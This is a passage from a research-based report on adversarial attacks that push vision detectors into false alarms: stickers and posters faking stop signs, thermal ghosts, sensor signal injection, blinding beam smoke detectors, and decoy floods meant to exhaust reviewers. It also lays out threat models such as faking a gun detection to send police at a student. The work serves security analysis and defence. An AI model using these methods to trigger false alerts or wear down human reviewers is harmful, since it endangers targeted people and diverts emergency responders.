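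A fixed camera makes this attack easier. A corridor camera always has the same view of the same wall, whereas a camera in a moving car views a sign from changing distances and angles. The attacker needs to simulate fewer views, so a smaller or fainter pattern might be enough, though these experiments did not test that.

### Stop signs that are not there

Eykholt and colleagues introduced the *creation attack*, which uses stickers to make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. They optimised the sticker pattern in two stages, first raising the probability that a bounding box contains any object and then the probability that the object is a stop sign. They stuck several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The detection threshold was only 0.1, so the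 share might have been much lower at 0.5. The team called the results preliminary and attributed the wide range to simulating too few viewing conditions.

The *appearing attack* of Zhao and colleagues was much more reliable. They printed a 60-centimetre square poster with one pattern nested inside another. The whole poster works from far away, and its centre works from close up, where the poster fills more of the picture. They filmed it outdoors with phone cameras and ran YOLOv3 on the video.

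| Conditions | Frames with a false stop sign |
|---|---|
| Cloudy, 5–10 m, up to 60° from the side | over 98% |
| Cloudy, 10–15 m, up to 45° from the side | over 70% |
| Cloudy, straight ahead, up to 25 m | over 80% |
| From a car at 30 km/h, straight road | 76% |
| From a car at 30 km/h, turning at a crossroads | 78% |

On a sunny day, the poster worked well between 5 and 15 metres, but reflections quickly weakened it beyond that. The appearing attack worked best at short range and from straight ahead, whereas the team's hiding attack worked best at long range and from the side. This makes sense because a camera has to resolve the pattern for a false object to appear, while a distant sign is hard to recognise even without stickers.

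Zhao and colleagues also ran the same videos through detectors they had not used to make the poster. Outdoors, the false stop sign appeared in 56% of frames on Mask R-CNN, 48% on Faster R-CNN and 47% on R-FCN, but only 8% on SSD. Indoors, the figures were 2%, 52%, 20% and 0%, respectively. The paper's headline figure for transfer, up to 90%, comes from the hiding attack.

A poster covered in abstract noise looks suspicious, but an attack can also be disguised as a company logo. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) describes logos made by a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The researchers adjusted the numbers, rather than the pixels, until a detector labelled the logo as a traffic sign. They kept the numbers within their normal range so that the result still looked like a logo. They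 printed nine logos, each 20 centimetres wide, and photographed each from six positions.

Three of the logos targeted each detector, giving 18 photographs per detector. At a confidence threshold of 50%, one version of Faster R-CNN misidentified the logo as a sign in all 18 photographs, another version in 16, and SSD in 5. No detector reacted to either of two ordinary logos. In digital tests, between 17% and 64% of the logos also fooled a detector they did not target.

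Newer methods use image generators that work from a text description. *MAGIC* (2024) describes one that requests a stop sign but leaves its usual shape, colour, text or pattern out of the description. The aim is an image that a detector still recognises as a stop sign but a person does not. According to *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the images often still contain the word "STOP" or a speed limit, which makes them recognisable to people. The method also depends on how well the generator has learned the object. Its success rate was 82.2% for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs.

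The stickers, the poster and the logos targeted detectors that are now outdated. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 date from 2016 and 2018, and the tests did not include newer models such as YOLOv12 or RT-DETR. The original prints would probably be much less effective against those models, since even detectors from the same period reacted to them very unevenly. But an attacker would compute a new pattern for a new detector, and the digital attacks of Liang and Pun suggest that current architectures do not prevent this.

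An attack's success also depends on the software around the detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-reading systems in cars commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed whenever the system could detect it, while a false sign may need to appear only briefly. Wildfire or gun-detection software that raises an alert on a single frame would likewise make false detections easier to cause than missed ones. Software that requires agreement between several frames would be harder to fool with stickers that work only a quarter of the time.

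### Light, heat and radio waves

An attacker can also interfere with the camera without changing the scene. *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack that uses lens flare, the stray patches that appear when bright light scatters inside a lens, along with the camera's automatic exposure control. Without these effects, a projector pointed at the lens would have to stand in front of an object for its pattern to appear over that object in the picture. In most ordinary cameras, the flare patches take the shape of the lens opening, which limits what an attacker can draw with them.

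Thermal cameras lack this limit because their round openings and special lenses preserve the shape of a heat source, according to *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026). A warm object with a human outline therefore produces a human-shaped *ghost* on the opposite side of the picture. The team tested this on one thermal camera outdoors, with the source 1 to 2 metres away. Faster R-CNN reported a false pedestrian in every image. At night, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 also did so in every image at 2 metres, but at 1 metre, where the ghost was too large, the rates were 76% for YOLOv5 and 61% for YOLOv8. When the camera was moving, the rates fell to 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8.

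The second method exploits the way many thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes. The camera estimates its own background noise and subtracts it from later images. If a heat source is in view during recalibration, the camera treats part of it as noise, so an imprint of its shape remains in the images after the source has gone. At night, these imprints caused false pedestrian detections in all images from two of the cameras and in 90% from the third. From a car driving at 40 km/h, the three cameras still produced false detections in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images, whichever detector the team used. The heat source had been half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third.

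These results are the newest here and involve more recent detectors than the poster tests. But Bhupathiraju and colleagues studied cameras for cars and drones. They note that fixed surveillance cameras more often recalibrate with a shutter, which blocks the view, so the imprint might not form. A hood around the lens reduces ghosts but narrows the view, which they consider acceptable for some surveillance systems.

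Radio waves can alter an image after the light has reached the sensor, but the results depend on the sensor type. CCD sensors are common in scientific and professional cameras, while most phones and security cameras have CMOS sensors. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) injected chosen grey or coloured pictures into CCD cameras in normal light. Its abstract reports that they validated the attack on 15 commercial cameras and demonstrated uses including fire detection. This comes closer to fabricating a fire than any poster does. The attacker can stay out of the camera's view but has to get near the camera and know its sensor, as *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) assumed for an earlier version of the method.

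Attackers have so far had less control over CMOS sensors. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes an attack that produced rainbow-like strips across the picture, not objects the attacker chose. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) added similar simulated strips to about three quarters of 10,000 driving images and left the rest unaltered for comparison. In clear weather, severe interference cut one detector's mAP from 79.6 to 29.1. Most of that drop probably came from missed objects rather than false detections. Coloured strips filling the picture also look like a camera fault.

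### A fire alarm without a camera

An optical beam smoke detector, unlike a camera, produces no image. It sends pulses of infrared light across a large hall, such as an airport terminal, and raises the alarm when smoke dims the light that comes back. In *The System That Cried Wolf*, Shin, Noh and colleagues (2020) induced false fire alarms in two commercial models from different manufacturers by overloading the receiver with invisible light from a distance. An overloaded receiver can no longer register the detector's own pulses, and the device treats their absence as smoke.

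The team read the manuals and data sheets of 16 products, nearly the whole market, and found no sign of a defence against this attack. It tested only two of the products and relied on the documents for the other 14. The attack needs a clear line of sight, which is easy to find in an open hall.

This is stronger evidence than most of the camera experiments, because the targets were finished products and the alarms were those that would reach a building's control panel. Depending on the installation, the panel can start an evacuation or notify the fire brigade without a person checking first. The attack is also simpler than one on a camera detector, because the device relies on a single light level rather than more than a million brightness values. With a camera, a reviewer can also look at the picture.

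The remedy is also simpler. Shin and colleagues built a prototype detector that sends a separate security warning when it receives too much light between its pulses, and it identified the attack. But 13 of the 16 products use only an older kind of wiring that cannot transmit such a warning. With this wiring, the control panel can show that there is a fault on the line, but not which detector has it or what kind of fault it is.

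### From ten metres to ten kilometres

How much of this applies to a camera depends largely on how many pixels the pattern fills. The table assumes an image 1,920 pixels wide. The school camera has a 90-degree view, and the tower camera has a 30-degree view because it takes 12 frames per full turn. The last column shows how wide a pattern must be to fill as many pixels as the 60-centimetre poster does at the school.

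| Camera and distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 60 cm poster | Width of an equivalent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, 10 m | 1 cm | 58 | 0.6 m |
| Tower, 1 km | 28 cm | 2 | 16 m |
| Tower, 5 km | 1.4 m | 0.4 | 80 m |
| Tower, 10 km | 2.8 m | 0.2 | 160 m |

The attacker might not need all 58 pixels. A wildfire detector has to react to small, faint plumes, and Zhao and colleagues targeted the part of YOLOv3 that finds small objects because it relies on fewer pixels and is easier to deceive. But even a pattern ten pixels wide would measure 28 metres across at 10 kilometres. Haze would also reduce its contrast. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains. Contrast falls by a constant factor per kilometre, so on a day with 20 kilometres of visibility, about 14% is left at 10 kilometres.

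A printed pattern on a distant hillside is a poor way to fake a wildfire. It would have to be the size of a building, and a reviewer who zoomed in would see that it was a printed sheet. Anyone able to put one up could more easily make real smoke, which would trigger the detector and also convince the reviewer.

Attacks at the camera avoid the problem of distance. Xue and colleagues mention earlier work that fooled image classifiers with a translucent sticker on the lens, and object that people would notice it, though on an unstaffed tower they might not. However, the camera turns, so the mark would appear in the same part of all 12 views, each of a different hillside. Light is less limited than print, because a lamp that covers much less than a pixel can still cause flare across a large part of the picture. Flare is pale and soft-edged, like the fog that already sets off smoke detectors,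 but none of these experiments tested whether flare does too. Radio interference would require someone to get close to the tower, and the precise version works only if the camera has a CCD sensor.

Distances at a school match those in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues' poster worked in over 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, and a corridor has steadier light than a road. If the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across before analysing it, the poster is still 19 pixels wide. The attacker would need the gun detector or a good surrogate for it. These studies produced false detections of signs, traffic lights and people. A poster that causes a false gun detection is plausible, but none of them demonstrated one.

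The reviewer is the bigger obstacle. Researchers who attack driverless cars try to make patterns that the car recognises as stop signs but people don't, because a passenger or passer-by might otherwise notice the trick. In a school, the attacker needs the reviewer to see a gun, and an abstract poster or a logo on a wall doesn't look like one. An object that does look like a gun in a blurry picture doesn't need an adversarial pattern, and the bag of crisps at Kenwood High School didn't have one.

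## Who could induce false alarms, and what would they gain?

There is no publicly documented case of someone altering an image to make a fire, mining or gun detector raise a false alarm. Intruders have taken over thousands of surveillance cameras, but the reported cases involve spying, ransom and vandalism. For now, working out who might fake an alert requires a *threat model*, a description of an attacker's goals, access, knowledge of the detector and limits. On that reasoning, a faint change to an image is a poor way to send out a fire engine, because a phone call can do it, and is better suited to wearing out the people who check alerts or making the software look useless.

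### Five goals

An attacker may just want to waste an agency's time and money. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, describes an enemy who uses decoys to cause false positives and keep military analysts busy. The researchers tested only attacks that hide objects and left decoys for later work. Illegal miners could also benefit if false alarms sent inspectors to untouched forest, but the miners would need a way to alter satellite images.

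Diverting crews from a real event takes better timing. An arsonist who wants to draw the nearest engines away from a real fire needs the false fire to appear at the right moment and stay believable until the crews are too far away to help.

An attacker can wear reviewers down with false alarms that are individually unconvincing, as long as there are enough of them. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes junk inputs that increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting the false ones.

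Sending police to a chosen person requires the most precision. The detection box has to appear around that person, and the reviewer has to believe the detection is real. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, and the result could be fatal.

An attacker may also want to discredit the detector so that its owner switches it off. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes owners who lose confidence in a system and waste money trying to fix it and doing its work by hand. This could benefit a criminal whom the cameras would otherwise catch, a competitor of the software's vendor, or an opponent of surveillance.

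Whether an attacker needs to fool the reviewer depends on the attacker's goal. Diverting a crew or directing police at someone fails if the reviewer cancels the alert in time, but an attacker who wants to wear reviewers down or discredit the detector can succeed even if reviewers cancel every alert.

### Four points of access

Anyone who can walk into a camera's view can alter the scene. An attacker can put up a poster without breaking in, but needs the detector or a good surrogate to design it. The poster works at the distances typical of school cameras, but not at the longer distances typical of forest cameras.

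Taking over a camera often requires little knowledge. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes a campaign that, in 35 days, compromised 14,530 cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua, most of them in Ukraine and Russia. The intruder got into 12,324 of them by guessing passwords, starting with obvious ones such as "admin". However, a login doesn't necessarily let an intruder add a computed pattern to every frame. That would probably require replacing the camera's software or routing the video through another computer.

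The video link and the server behind it offer the most control, because an attacker there can change the exact pixels that the detector receives. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software*, reports that intruders have entered company networks through the camera management software that runs on such servers. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an attacker with this access can also do more destructive things than alter pictures.

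Their experiments suggest that such an attacker could succeed without knowing much about the model. With full knowledge of a small image classifier, the attack cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. Without the training pictures or the model's design, it still cut accuracy to 18%. That second result probably overstates what an uninformed attacker could do, because the substitute pictures came from the same public collection and any wrong label counted as a success. *Adversarial Attacks on Artificial Intelligence of Things-based Operational Technologies in Theme Parks* comes closer to real surveillance. It altered frames from a public collection of crime footage and cut the accuracy of three models from 81–87% to 55–61%. Accuracy counts missed crimes and false alarms together, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the attack would have raised.

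One attack on the server exploits image shrinking and doesn't require the model. Software usually shrinks a large picture before analysing it, and some methods use only a few of the original pixels. In 2021 the security company F-Secure illustrated this with a photograph of a full car park, 2,048 pixels wide, that looked half empty once software had shrunk it to 256. If the method keeps one original pixel for each new one, the attacker has to change at most one pixel in 64. The same attack could presumably put smoke into the small picture that the detector analyses, while a reviewer who opens the large one sees a clear hillside with a faint grid over it. The attacker has to know the final size and the shrinking method, which F-Secure says they can often guess.

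The model's supply chain consists of the training pictures, ready-made models and software packages that developers build on. An attacker can publish a tampered model and wait for a company to adopt it. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* notes that the tampering can affect only chosen categories, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. F-Secure gives the example of a model that counts a certain company logo as a car. Its analysis is theoretical, but one route it describes had worked in demonstrations that tricked major technology companies' systems into downloading fake versions of software packages.

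| Access point | Goals it serves best | Knowledge needed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Directing police at a person; discrediting the detector | The detector or a good surrogate, and the camera's view | Short range; people on the spot can see it |
| Camera | Wearing reviewers down; discrediting the detector | Often just a password to get in; the detector or a surrogate to design a pattern | Little control over individual pixels |
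| Video link or server | All five | A way into the network, plus the detector, a surrogate or the shrinking method | Requires a serious break-in |
| Supply chain | Wasting resources; wearing reviewers down; discrediting the detector | Which models, pictures or packages the developers use | Slow; hard to time without a trigger in the scene |

The table reflects what each access point makes easy, and a determined attacker could combine them.

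### Using up attention

A flood of decoy alerts can hide a real event even if operators recognize every decoy as false. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, named this *informational denial of service*. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone floods a computer with requests until it can't serve its real users. Decoy alerts instead use up the operators' attention, memory and capacity for careful thought.

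Their longer paper, *RADAMS* (2021), gives the example of a nuclear power plant. An intruder repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The failed logins set off so many alerts that the operators don't respond in time to the one about the temperature.

The paper also works out how decoys interrupt a reviewer. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and each takes a time d to check. The reviewer turns to every new alert that appears, so they finish a check only if nothing interrupts it. Software can help by making the next m alerts less noticeable. Leaving the reviewer's skill aside, the chance of finishing a check is then the chance that no more than m alerts arrive during it:

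P = Σ e^(−βd) · (βd)ⁿ / n!, summed from n = 0 to m

| Average number of new alerts during one check (βd) | Chance of finishing, no help | Chance of finishing, next three alerts played down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 98% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 4 | 2% | 43% |

Only the product of β and d matters, so an attacker can get the same effect by sending twice as many alerts or by sending alerts that take twice as long to check. A false box over drifting haze would do more harm than one over clear blue sky, because a reviewer has to zoom in on the haze and compare it with other views.

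Software that plays down alerts by making them less noticeable has a drawback, because nobody checks those alerts. Still, in Huang and Zhu's simulations, where attacks arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, playing down three alerts at a time worked best. It cut the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert.

The attacker's best mix of decoys and real attacks depends on how much a decoy costs. Huang and Zhu gave their simulated attacker $270 a day and assumed that a real attack cost 4 cents. When a decoy cost half as much, the attacker did best with about equal numbers of each. At that mix, the budget buys 9,000 attacks a day, including decoys, or about one every ten seconds. When a decoy cost only a tenth as much as a real attack, more decoys always did more damage, and once they made up over 80% of the total, playing down alerts no longer helped. Someone who can add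 a universal perturbation to a camera's video would be in the second situation, since each further decoy costs almost nothing.

These results come entirely from simulated operators in an industrial control room. A missed alert matters less in a wildfire network because a growing fire sets off further alerts, so decoys would probably only delay the response. The number of decoys needed depends on how many people are on duty.

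### Making a detector look wrong

The closest experiment on discrediting a detector used text rather than images. Websites use classifiers to sort posts, for example to find hate speech, and some people reword their posts to fool these classifiers. An *attack detector* looks for signs of such rewording and flags suspicious posts for a human moderator. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tests an attack that adds words to trigger the attack detector while leaving the classifier's label correct. The moderator sees a warning about an attack next to an obviously correct label and concludes that the warning is wrong.

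Rusert tested this on news stories and film reviews. On average, RedHerring lowered the accuracy of three attack detectors by 39 to 62 percentage points, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. Three people then judged 120 texts, seeing both the classifier's label and the attack detector's result. They agreed with the attack detector on 87% of the unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by an ordinary attack and only 41% of the RedHerring texts.

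The experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to find out whether distrusting individual verdicts leads people to switch a system off. The three people also agreed only moderately with one another. An outsider can't carry out the attack on a smoke detector that only authorised staff can use, because the attack has to query both models repeatedly and see their confidence scores.

The idea carries over to images, though, with a reviewer who can see that the hillside is empty taking the place of the second model that stays right. An attacker who wants to make the software look broken does better with an invisible perturbation than with a realistic fake, because the reviewer then sees a box drawn around nothing. Pasting convincing smoke into the picture would make the software appear to be working.

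### A forest network

An arsonist who wants to burn a valley watched by a network like ALERTCalifornia might use a false alarm to send the nearest fire engines elsewhere. The public camera feeds would help the arsonist choose a ridge for the false fire, but altering the video would require breaking into the link or the server. The arsonist would also have to design a pattern, probably on a surrogate model, that makes the detector draw one box in a believable place. If several cameras cover the ridge, the software compares their angles, so the arsonist may have to alter more than one video consistently.

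A reviewer then zooms in and sees no smoke. If Cal Fire has already begun sending engines, as SeLegue described, a dispatcher recalls them within a few minutes, so the attacker gains little for a great deal of work.

A patient arsonist might do better by triggering a false alert on the same ridge every morning for weeks. Reviewers could come to expect it and dismiss it at a glance. The developers might even train the software to ignore that spot, as they did with the steam from the Geysers. The arsonist could then light the real fire there, even if no one had believed any of the false alerts.

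The plan requires access for weeks, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note that decoys give the defender adversarial pictures to train on. The plan would fail if the developers taught the software to ignore the pattern instead of the place. A passer-by or a camera on another hill could also report the real fire.

### A school camera

Suppose someone wants armed police to confront a particular student. They guess the password to the school's camera system, reach the server that stores the video, and add a perturbation that makes the detector report a gun in the student's hand. The alert goes to a monitoring centre like the one ZeroEyes runs, where a reviewer sees a red box around an empty hand. The reviewer will probably cancel the alert, unless the picture is so blurred that the hand could be holding something.

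Anyone who can alter the video this way could instead paste in a picture of a gun, which would fool both the detector and the reviewer without any knowledge of the model. In moving video the gun would have to follow the hand from frame to frame, but the reviewer may decide from a single still. The perturbation is useful mainly if the student happens to be holding a phone or a dark umbrella and the detector's score is just below the threshold. A small change to the image could then trigger an alert, and the reviewer would have to judge a real object that looks a little like a gun.

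### Cheaper ways to send out the fire brigade

An attacker could raise a false alarm more simply by phone, without access to any camera or knowledge of any model. *Swatting* means reporting an emergency that isn't happening, such as a bomb or a shooting, to provoke a massive response. It is also getting easier. According to *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026), callers increasingly use AI to generate voices and sound effects that make their stories believable. Officials still learn of most Californian wildfires by phone, so a false report of smoke would arrive in the usual way.

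A forged picture can also cause a false alarm without passing through a detector. In November 2026 someone circulated an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge near Wyoming, Michigan. Dunmire (2026) reports in *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police* that the picture raised questions about how such fakes could strain the local police. An attacker willing to go to the forest can light a smoky fire instead of forging a picture.

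Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compared an adversarial perturbation with cruder ways to stop software from recognising speakers in Chinese recordings. The software's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% with the perturbation, 56% with added static, and 32% with a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the perturbation came from a method for fooling transcription software. It also concerns hiding a speaker instead of inventing one, but it supports their general conclusion that simpler tricks are often cheaper and work better.

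For an attacker who wants one dispatch on one day, the objection is right. A perturbation has advantages in a few other situations.

An attacker can repeat a false alarm with less risk through a camera than by phone. Dispatchers would soon grow suspicious of a caller who reported smoke on the same ridge every morning, and each call would give the police another chance to trace it. If a camera repeatedly reported the same smoke, it would look faulty.

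A faint perturbation also gives the attacker deniability, because the false alarm looks like an ordinary software error. A hoax call is clearly a crime once a crew has found nothing, and a pasted gun remains visible in the stored picture. Police handcuffed the student at Kenwood High School after the software made a real mistake, and an attack with the same result could be explained the same way.

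The last case is a pipeline that acts on an alert before anyone looks at the image, for example one that launched a drone or started an evacuation automatically. A forged image would also work there, but a perturbed one would help the attacker afterwards, because an investigator who opened it would find nothing wrong with it.

### What intruders have done so far

Most known intruders into camera systems wanted to watch the footage. *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, describes the use of hacked cameras for military surveillance in conflict zones. The hackers who broke into the American camera company Verkada in 2021 shared footage that appeared to come from a Tesla site in China and a county jail in Alabama (Fortune, 2021). Sometimes no break-in is necessary. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) discusses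 a company that had left its own cameras exposed.

Other attackers have stopped cameras from recording. In January 2017, eight days before a presidential inauguration, ransomware infected 123 of the 187 recorders for public cameras in Washington, DC, according to Police Magazine's *Hackers Hit DC Police Surveillance Cams Days Before Trump Inauguration* (2017). Police cameras could not record for about three days. The Alabama jail took its own cameras offline after the Verkada break-in. An attacker who wants a system switched off may therefore only have to show that they got in, without causing any false alarms.

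Two cases from October 2026 come closer to tampering with what a camera shows. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team found intruders had changed the settings of Dahua cameras and recorders and created accounts for themselves. *В Казани хакеры взломали более 14 500 камер наблюдения* (Akinina, 2026) reports that strange captions and obscene drawings appeared on the screens of hacked Dahua cameras in the Russian region of Tatarstan, including some in schools. This Russian news report relies on a Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, intruders have already changed the picture on school cameras, though there is no sign that they were trying to trigger a detector. Many cameras have a built-in function for adding captions, so the intruders may not have needed to alter the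 video itself.

The lack of a recorded attack is only partly reassuring. A campaign that repeatedly sent crews or police to the wrong place would probably attract an investigation. But a few false alerts that reviewers cancelled would look like ordinary errors, and reviewers have little reason to examine the pixels. If the operator keeps only a compressed copy of the frame, compression may also have removed the adversarial pattern.

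## How easily are forest monitoring models pushed into false alarms?

Researchers have made an experimental model label every test patch of intact Amazon forest as a mine by changing brightness values by at most four steps out of 255. Random noise with the same limit, which requires access to the image data but no knowledge of the model, caused the same error in almost half of the patches. The evidence on wildfire smoke is weaker because the main study used no optimised attack and tested only pictures that contained real smoke. Its results therefore don't show how often a detector would report smoke where there is none.

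### Forest that looks like a mine

In *Adversarial Attacks as a Diagnostic Tool for a Mining Detection Network*, a short paper for a Brazilian security symposium in 2026, Grupioni, Santos and colleagues trained a small network to recognise mines in satellite pictures of the Brazilian Amazon. They used 2,600 colour patches from Sentinel-2 satellite images taken in 2024. Half of the patches show preserved forest, and the other half contain mines, sorted into ten groups of 130 by how much of the patch the mine covers. The network classifies each patch without drawing boxes around mines. Its three convolutional blocks slide filters of three by three pixels across the patch and pass on how strongly each filter responds.

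The test set had 200 forest patches and 200 with mines. On unaltered images, the network never labelled forest as a mine, and it found 172 of the mines. Of the 28 it missed, 17 came from the two groups with the least mining.

The team then altered the patches in several ways and counted false mines and hidden mines separately, including only patches that the network had classified correctly before the change. A single accuracy figure would have been misleading, because an attack that makes the network label every patch "mining" leaves it correct on every real mine.

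| Change to the image | Forest labelled as mining | Mines hidden (under 20% of patch) | Mines hidden (20–50%) | Mines hidden (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 4/255 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-pass noise, 4/255 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform brightening, about 13/255 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign method, 4/255 | 100% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 94% | 70% | 58% | 36% |

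The fast gradient sign method caused all 200 forest patches to be misclassified as "mining". When used to hide mines, it worked on only 9 of 172 (5.2%).

### Why random noise works

Random noise did almost nothing in the earlier worked example because its changes nearly cancelled out. Here noise converted 90 of the 200 forest patches, which suggests that the network responds to something that noise almost always increases.

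Grupioni and colleagues compared the random noise with *low-pass noise*, which has the same maximum change and the same tiny effect on average brightness but varies smoothly. Neighbouring pixels get lighter or darker together, which produces broad, faint blotches instead of fine grain. The low-pass noise caused a false alarm in one of 200 forest patches. If both kinds of noise were equally effective, a gap this large between their results would occur by chance about twice in 10³¹ experiments.

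Overall brightness was not the cause either. Brightening a patch evenly shifted its average 500 times as much as the random noise did, yet only 1% of the forest was relabelled as "mining". A simulated white fog, which shifted the average almost twice as much again, caused 12% to be relabelled.

That leaves fine texture, meaning differences between neighbouring pixels. Preserved forest varies little from one pixel to the next, while a mine breaks the surface into bare soil, ponds and tracks. Grupioni and colleagues conclude that the grain gives the forest the kind of variation the network has learned to associate with mining.

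A simple calculation shows why this works in only one direction. Suppose a model just measures how much the pixels in a patch vary, as a standard deviation. Independent noise adds to the variance, which is the square of that number. Noise spread evenly between −4 and +4 steps has a variance of 8²/12, or about 5.3. If the forest has a standard deviation of 2 steps and the mine has one of 10, the noise changes them as follows:

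forest: √(2² + 5.3) ≈ 3.1

mine: √(10² + 5.3) ≈ 10.3

The forest's variation rises by half and the mine's by 3%. These starting values are invented, and the real network computes something more complicated. But a model of this kind would behave like the one in the table, because noise can add texture to a smooth picture but can't remove it from a rough one. In the table, random noise created many false mines and hid no real ones.

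### Is it cheaper to exhaust the analysts?

The fast gradient sign method was 19 times as likely to change the network's classification of a forest patch as that of a mine patch. Grupioni and colleagues infer that injecting false positives is the easy way to attack this network, which against an enforcement agency means "exhausting the analysts rather than hiding a mine". Huang and Zhu described the same kind of attack, an informational denial of service, with failed logins instead of satellite patches.

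However, the ratio of 19 to 1 depends on the crudeness of this one-step attack. Projected gradient descent, with a quarter of the budget, still made the network label 94% of the forest as mines. It also hid roughly half of the real mines, ranging from 36% to 70% depending on their size, so false mines were only about twice as easy to produce as hidden ones. The one-step attack hides so few mines because a single large step leaves fine grain on the picture, which this network classifies as mining. Its success at hiding mines falls as the budget grows.

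An illegal miner who had the network's weights and could alter the images would therefore have little reason to cause false alarms. Hiding the mine is more direct, and it works best on small mines, which enforcement agencies most want to catch early. The argument about exhausted analysts is more convincing for an intruder who can alter the images but doesn't have the model. Random noise takes no effort to produce, and in this test it created false mines without hiding any real ones.

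A miner without access to the images can still cover the site. The team simulated this by blending dark, canopy-coloured shapes into the image patches to resemble tarpaulins seen from above. The shapes caused no false alarms and hid at most 13% of the real mines.

False mine alerts could exhaust analysts, depending on how the intruder spreads them out. Suppose an agency monitors 10,000 patches of forest and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert. Adding noise to the image of every patch would produce about 4,500 alerts and 375 hours of work. But nobody would check them one by one, because alerts for mines across nearly half the forest overnight would obviously be a fault. A few dozen altered images a week would be harder to dismiss, but an analyst who opened one would see ordinary forest and could download the public Sentinel-2 image again to compare.

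### A network that only had to recognise forest

All 1,300 patches without mines come from preserved forest, which Grupioni and colleagues treat as both the study's main limitation and its most useful finding. The network never had to distinguish mines from ploughed fields, sandbanks, dirt roads or burn scars. It could separate the two classes by texture alone, so it did not need to learn what a mine looks like.

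The perfect score on clean forest therefore means little. A real monitoring system also processes fields and riverbanks, and this network might well label many of them as mines even without an attack. Even for untouched forest, finding no errors in only 200 patches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would produce many false alarms across the Amazon.

The same limitation applies to the attack results. A network that had learned the shape of mining scars might not react to faint grain, or might be fooled only by much larger changes to the image. The 45% figure is better treated as a warning about one way of building a training set than as an estimate for mining detectors in general. Amazon Mining Watch also uses Sentinel-2 images, but Grupioni and colleagues did not test its model.

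They recommend rebuilding the image collection to include bare soil, shallow water, farmland, roads and burn scars before trying to defend the network. They argue that training it on attacked images now would mostly reinforce its reliance on the shortcut.

### Do other satellite models rely on texture?

Grupioni and colleagues cite a well-known 2019 claim that convolutional networks favour texture over shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the older experiment, researchers showed networks pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture, and recorded which object the networks named. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. On everyday photographs, a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away the texture,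 but only 28% after they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes.

On five collections of satellite and aerial images, smoothing away the texture cut accuracy substantially, and by more than it did for everyday photographs or medical images. Burgert and colleagues suggest that many land-use classes, such as fields and residential areas, are textures more than objects. So the general claim behind the Amazon paper is doubtful, but its specific diagnosis fits the best evidence on overhead images. The fit is loose because those collections have much finer pixels than Sentinel-2 images, so texture in them can mean rows of crops or roof tiles. In Sentinel-2 images, texture means differences between squares of ground ten metres across.

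Smooth changes can also be harmful. The low-pass noise in the Amazon test was random, but an attacker can optimise a smooth pattern just as well as a grainy one. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial fog in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. They built the fog from six layers of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer artists use for clouds. Each layer has twice the detail and half the strength of the one before. They then used the classifier's gradients to adjust the fog until the classifier gave the label they wanted.

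Zhuang and colleagues' optimised fog succeeded on 97.7% of images in one public collection of land-use scenes and 99.9% in another. Its highest success rate against a model that the attack had not used was 84%. The fog also survived image compression and filtering better than pixel-level patterns did. The fog in the Amazon study came from the same kind of noise without any optimisation, and it made the model misclassify 12% of the forest. These results are not directly comparable because Zhuang and colleagues used fog of a different density and attacked different models, none of which issues forest alerts. But a network that passes a test with random fog could still fail against optimised fog. The fog is purely digital, so an attacker would need access to the image data.

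### Comparing two dates

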